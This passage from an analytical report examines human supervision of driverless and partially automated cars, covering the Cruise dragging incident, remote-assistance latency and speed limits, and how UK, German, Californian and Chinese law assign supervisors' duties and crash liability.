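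According to Teslarati, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise then stopped operating its whole fleet. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report came out in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car until its final stop. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

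So the picture that could have prevented the dragging existed, but a remote worker would have had very little time to use it. If the taxi's speed rose and fell steadily, peaking at 7 mph, it covered the 6 metres in about four seconds. The alert supervisor's response time of 1.7 seconds plus a signal round trip at Waymo's US delay comes to 2 seconds, so a worker with a stop button who was already watching the correct camera would have stopped the car about halfway through those 6 metres.

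Probably nobody was watching that closely. A Cruise spokesperson said that remote assistance was in session for 2% to 4% of the time a car was on the road, and that the advisers gave route guidance and did not control the car. A worker who joined because of the collision would have had four seconds to find the right camera and make sense of a pair of legs at the edge of the picture. Exponent's analysis supports the view that a person could have recognised the danger, but it does not show that a person could have interrupted the manoeuvre.

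The better opportunity came before the taxi moved again. It had stopped, so waiting for an answer would have blocked traffic for a minute at most. The software could have shown a remote worker the question "Is it certain that nobody is touching or under the car?" and kept the car still until someone answered yes. The worker would then have had as much time as they needed. Unlike the question about the Austin school bus, this one leads an unsure person to the cautious answer, which is no.

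Waymo told Markey that its cars, by contrast, pull over after a collision whether or not staff confirm it. The company said an alert asking for confirmation reaches staff in about 100 milliseconds. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape on a fast road, where a stationary car is a hazard. But if someone is lying under the car, their safety depends entirely on the sensors recognising that they are there.

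### Slow driving or advice only

One strong argument for letting remote staff drive is that stranded cars are dangerous. Both BlueCruise crashes involved cars standing in motorway lanes, and a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. Motional lets remote assistants give advice but not drive. When they cannot free a car, it sends field staff, which works if someone is nearby.

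Waymo has built a tool that lets a senior agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. The fixed angles prevent the over-correction that delay encourages, because the agent chooses a direction and then only has to decide when to stop.

One of the two main arguments made by companies that refuse remote driving is that a car driving itself can reject bad advice, whereas a remote driver's commands may have no such check. Tesla lists limits on speed and acceleration among its safeguards, but whatever safeguards were active did not stop its cars from hitting a fence and a barricade.

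The second is security. Aurora built its trucks so that nobody can steer or brake them from a distance, so a hacker cannot either. Tesla relies on encryption, hardware keys for its operators and the speed limit. If the car itself enforces that limit, an intruder could do much less damage than at full speed, though still more than one who could only make suggestions.

Better software also weakens the case for remote driving because fewer situations call for it. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Because these figures are shares rather than totals, they show only that Motional's software now handles such obstacles better than it handles the other situations that lead to remote interactions.

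A limit of 10 mph is hard to defend on this evidence. Moving a car 20 metres to the kerb takes 4.5 seconds at 10 mph and 22 seconds at 2 mph. The higher speed saves about 18 seconds, but the car carries 25 times the energy into anything it hits. With the delay assumed above, it also needs about 10 metres to stop, while a car at 2 mph needs less than 2. The Houston crash shows that a remote driver can still hit things at 2 mph, but that the damage is small. Backing out of a 200-metre dead end at that speed would be tedious, taking nearly four minutes, but few longer rescues are so urgent that four minutes matters.

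Leaving the car's own collision avoidance on would help more than any speed limit, except when the car has stopped for an obstacle that isn't there, which is when the remote driver is needed most. The driver can then move the car only by overriding the software, but a driver who is able to do that might also override it when the obstacle is real, such as a fence. Requiring the driver to check the obstacle from a second camera, and allowing the override only at walking pace, would reduce that risk but take a few more seconds.

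## What different laws require of the human supervisor

Tesla chose its own 10 mph limit for remote drivers. Lawmakers have begun to set rules for other parts of the supervisor's job, and those rules vary widely.

| Design | Must the person watch? | How much warning must they get? | How many vehicles may one person oversee? | Who answers for a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, person in the driving seat | No | Long enough to take control | One | The company behind the system, until the warning period ends |
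| Germany, conditional automation | No, but they must stay ready | "Sufficient" time | One | The vehicle's keeper, and the driver unless they can show they took care |
| Germany, driverless | Not constantly | "Sufficient" time | No number set | The keeper, the manufacturer for defects, and the supervisor if negligent |
| California, driverless | Not constantly | No minimum set | No number set | The manufacturer answers to the regulator, and courts decide on damages |
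| China, taxis | In effect yes, to be able to take control | No minimum set | One from inside the taxi, up to three remotely | The operating company, with duties divided by contract |

### The person in the driving seat

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel this way legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. BlueCruise and Tesla's supervised system need a driver to keep watching, so neither could qualify, and their users keep all the duties of an ordinary driver.

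Some authorised vehicles will still need a person ready to take control, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". The Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines this as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the vehicle is driven. This immunity does not cover the user's own condition, such as being drunk, or setting off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state.

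The UK term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". The Act requires that the user have enough time after the demand to prepare and take control, but it does not set a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely during this period, and a second signal must mark its end. Disabled users must be able to perceive the demand.

The immunity normally ends at that second signal. Based on the curves given earlier, about one in a hundred drivers who were reading would still not be in control after ten seconds, the minimum under UN Regulation 157. The Act partly protects these drivers. The car must deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and if the car does not, the user is not liable for the result.

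A user who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the warning period had not run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's data. The Act lets the government require companies to record this data and share it with public authorities and insurers, but the detailed rules will determine how easily an accused user could obtain it.

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), has covered conditional automation since 2017. The driver may turn their attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to respond. They must take over without delay if the system requests it, or if they should recognise from obvious circumstances that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

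In Germany, a driver may lawfully read but can still be at fault for missing something obvious. The UK immunity has no equivalent duty to notice obvious problems. A burst tyre would be obvious to someone reading, but a stationary van that the car has failed to detect would not, so the German duty adds little protection against silent failures.

### The person outside the vehicle

German law creates the role of "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, a named person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and traffic safety is not at risk. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor sets that would endanger people.

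Under these rules, it would have been illegal for the agent in the Austin school bus case to guess. The vehicle's duty to refuse might have helped less, because the Waymo car sent its question when its software could not determine whether passing was allowed.

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's regulation, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the supervisor to have a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, the manufacturer's training and a driving licence. Helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, and every year they must pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. That test is closer to the real job than the degree is, because an engineer is not necessarily quick at understanding what is happening on an unfamiliar street.

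Under German law, the supervisor must investigate the cause of a safe stop before the vehicle may continue. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, its removal comes before the investigation. This rule suits rare, isolated stops. If all 1,593 of Waymo's long stops in the San Francisco power cut had counted as safe stops under that law, 70 agents would each have had to investigate about 23 stops in eleven hours.

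Neither the duties in the German act nor the regulation's section on supervisors limits how many vehicles one person may supervise. But the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must ensure that the supervisor's tasks are done, so a company with too few supervisors to do them would break the law.

Rules that California finalised on 28 April 2026 require both remote drivers and remote assistants to hold a driving licence, which can be foreign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo can therefore keep its staff in the Philippines. Remote staff must also be trained and able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop.

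Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no limit for remote drivers of cars. Uber's reformed test programme was stricter than even the truck rule, allowing four hours per shift in the driver's seat.

California regulates response time more strictly. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. During the power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. To meet a time limit, a company must have enough staff for its busiest hour, which a fixed ratio of people to vehicles may not ensure. The limit does not cover requests from the cars.

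The new reporting rules also don't require companies to report a driverless car that stops and waits in a traffic lane unless somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. At most 63 of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut would have met that condition.

California has also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which recorded each time a test operator had to take over for safety. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a system failure. If a company does not class a perception error as a system failure, the public record may omit the silent failures that matter most for judging supervision, such as when the software misses a pedestrian and the operator brakes.

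China comes closest to requiring someone to watch. Its Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a trained safety officer inside taxis with conditional or high automation. "Fully autonomous" taxis may use remote officers instead, if the city approves, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Officers must be able to take control in an emergency.

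At the Chinese ratio of one officer to three cars, a fleet of 3,000 taxis would need 1,000 officers if all the cars were on the road. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of that size. In the earlier staffing example, the 800 cars in the blacked-out city needed 160 agents, and the Chinese ratio would supply 267. On the example's normal day, the ratio would supply 667 officers for 2,000 cars, but there would be only enough requests to keep 17 of them busy. The other 650 would only watch cars that hardly ever fail, a task people do poorly.

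The ratio also does not change as the cars become more reliable. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of 500,000 Chinese robotaxis by 2030. If all of them were running at once, the ratio would require about 167,000 officers.

China requires a remote officer to monitor a taxi so that the officer can take over at once. Under the UK definition, a taxi monitored this way is not travelling "autonomously", so in Britain the monitoring would count as evidence that the vehicle was not ready to drive itself.

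The Chinese guidelines do little to keep officers attentive. They do not require the vehicle to alert an officer who looks away. The vehicle must save data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash, including video showing the driver's state, so investigators can check whether the officer was watching.

### Which rules apply in practice

Many of these provisions have barely been used. The first part of the UK Act, which covers authorisation, transition demands and operators, was still not in force in June 2026. The immunity protects only users of authorised vehicles, and the government cannot authorise any until both houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles.

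Germany's rules are in force, but in April 2026 no vehicle had an operating permit for high automation, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Driverless technology was running only in trials, which the German regulation requires an on-site supervisor to monitor constantly. The person in these vehicles was therefore doing the job of a test operator, and the remote supervisor's role existed mainly in law rather than in practice.

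California's rules are in force and apply to fleets already on the road. The California DMV can suspend a company's permit, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists narrower penalties, such as limits on the company's fleet size, area or speed. In 2026, police gained the power to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty.

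China's guidelines have the weakest standing because they are a trial version, and the Georgetown University centre that translated them had found no final version by October 2025. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, reports that a binding national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will take effect on 1 July, and S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* gives the year as 2027.

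The February 2026 draft of that standard would require a car whose driver ignores a takeover request to move somewhere it does not obstruct traffic and stop there, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). That is stricter than UN Regulation 157, which lets a car stop in its lane if it cannot change lanes.

### Federal proposals in the United States

On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill to set national standards for remote assistance. The bill would cover where remote assistants work, how much delay the connection may have, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The announcement contained no figures, such as a maximum delay or a number of vehicles per person. If the bill is introduced, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

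Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* says his concerns about overseas staff are partly about national security and privacy. Those concerns may justify limits on where staff work, but there is little evidence that such limits would improve safety. Staff in the United States gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus and were driving in Tesla's remote-driving crashes.

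Reporting looks like the most useful of the four subjects because the companies have disclosed so little. A rule requiring them to report waiting times and wrong answers would fill the gap California has left.

### One undetected van under each law

Suppose a car is driving itself at 80 km/h and the person in the driving seat, if there is one, is reading. A broken-down van comes into view 150 metres ahead. The system wrongly classifies the lane as clear and issues no takeover request, and the car hits the van, killing the van's driver. An alert person at the wheel would have needed 73 metres to react and stop, so they could have prevented the crash with about 3.5 seconds to spare.

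| Design | Did the supervisor break a duty? | Who is at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation, in any of these places | Yes | The driver, though a court might also blame the manufacturer |
| UK, user-in-charge | No, because there was no transition demand | The company behind the system |
| Germany, conditional automation | Probably not, because nothing obvious alerted them | The manufacturer if the system was defective, but the keeper must pay in any case |
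| Germany, technical supervisor | No, because the vehicle sent no signal | As above |
| California, remote assistant | No, because the vehicle sent no request | Probably the manufacturer |
| China, officer in the taxi | Probably | The officer, the operating company or both |
| China, remote officer with three taxis | Unclear | As above |

The same collision is the driver's fault under partial automation and the company's under the UK scheme, because the laws differ in what they allow the person to do beforehand. In both cases, a person who was watching could have prevented it.

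In the UK, the government could suspend the vehicle's authorisation, since the company behind the system has general responsibility for keeping it safe. If there had been no user-in-charge, liability could fall on the licensed operator, that company or an insurer, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm Ashfords.

Suppose instead that the British user looks up, grabs the wheel and swerves into another car. The immunity still applies if the vehicle's error caused the collision and the user drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in the circumstances. The rule is sensible because a user who feared prosecution might not try to prevent a crash.

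In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable whether or not anyone made a mistake, and a software fault is no excuse. The victim's family can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries, which is twice the usual limit. A driver is presumed to be at fault but can escape liability by showing that they took proper care. A technical supervisor is not presumed to be at fault, so the claimant must prove negligence.

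The German insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because insurers cannot get the data they need to prove a software fault. A new EU directive should help because it explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof where a system is too complex for the claimant to show the defect. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026.

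In China, a safety officer's responsibility may depend on a contract. The guidelines give the operating company the main responsibility for safety, but also tell it to agree with the manufacturer and the safety officers on each party's duties. An officer who needs the job would find it hard to refuse a clause that makes them responsible for every missed hazard.

The remote Chinese officer may have had little chance of preventing the crash. Suppose the officer looks at each of three screens in turn for five seconds, and the connection adds a 0.3-second delay. The officer must then look at the right screen within about 3.2 seconds of the van appearing. The chance of that is (5 + 3.2) ÷ 15, or about 55%, even for someone who never loses concentration and recognises the van at once.

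Markey's proposed bill covers four subjects, but regulating them would not have changed the result. Even a well-qualified assistant in the same country with a fast connection has no reason to look at a car that has not sent a request.

### Does a duty to watch keep people attentive?

A legal duty can influence deliberate decisions, such as whether to start a film, drink before a trip or climb into the back seat. It also gives employers and carmakers a reason to set and enforce rules. If watching were optional, more people would probably stop, and a system that needs a watching driver would then have no safeguard against failures it gives no warning of.

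ETSC's vehicle safety specialist, Frank Mütze, argues in *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles* that driverless cars should have a professional backup driver until companies prove them safer than human drivers. But the backup driver's attention is likely to fade while the company collects that proof. Uber's car in Tempe had a professional backup driver who was inattentive, and prosecuting her afterward could not prevent the crash.

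Any single glance away from the road is also unlikely to lead to punishment after a crash. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, or every 200 hours at 50 mph. A five-second look at a phone then has about a 1-in-144,000 chance of coinciding with the start of an error. If engineers make errors ten times rarer, the chance falls to 1 in 1.4 million. The threat of punishment therefore weakens as the system improves, as do the driver's own reasons for watching. An alert for every long look away does not depend on the failure rate, which is a reason to support the NTSB's call for mandatory driver-monitoring standards.

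The law also cannot make drivers understand what they see. A driver may watch a hazard but wait for the car to act, as drivers did on the Volvo track. Calling this negligence would treat a common human response as a personal failing and would not change the design that produced it.

The better argument for a duty to watch is therefore limited. It is fair to punish people who choose to stop supervising, but a company should answer for lapses it could expect from ordinary, conscientious people. The UK Act applies this principle to the user-in-charge, who is liable only after a warning and enough time to respond. Drivers using partial automation have a harder job, but the Act gives them no such protection.

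Lawmakers could extend the principle to those drivers by making the manufacturer pay for any crash in which its own monitoring software had rated the driver attentive. Ford would then have been liable for the San Antonio crash. A manufacturer might respond by rating too many drivers inattentive. But if each inattentive rating had to trigger an alert, needless alerts would annoy customers, which would give the manufacturer a reason to measure attention accurately.
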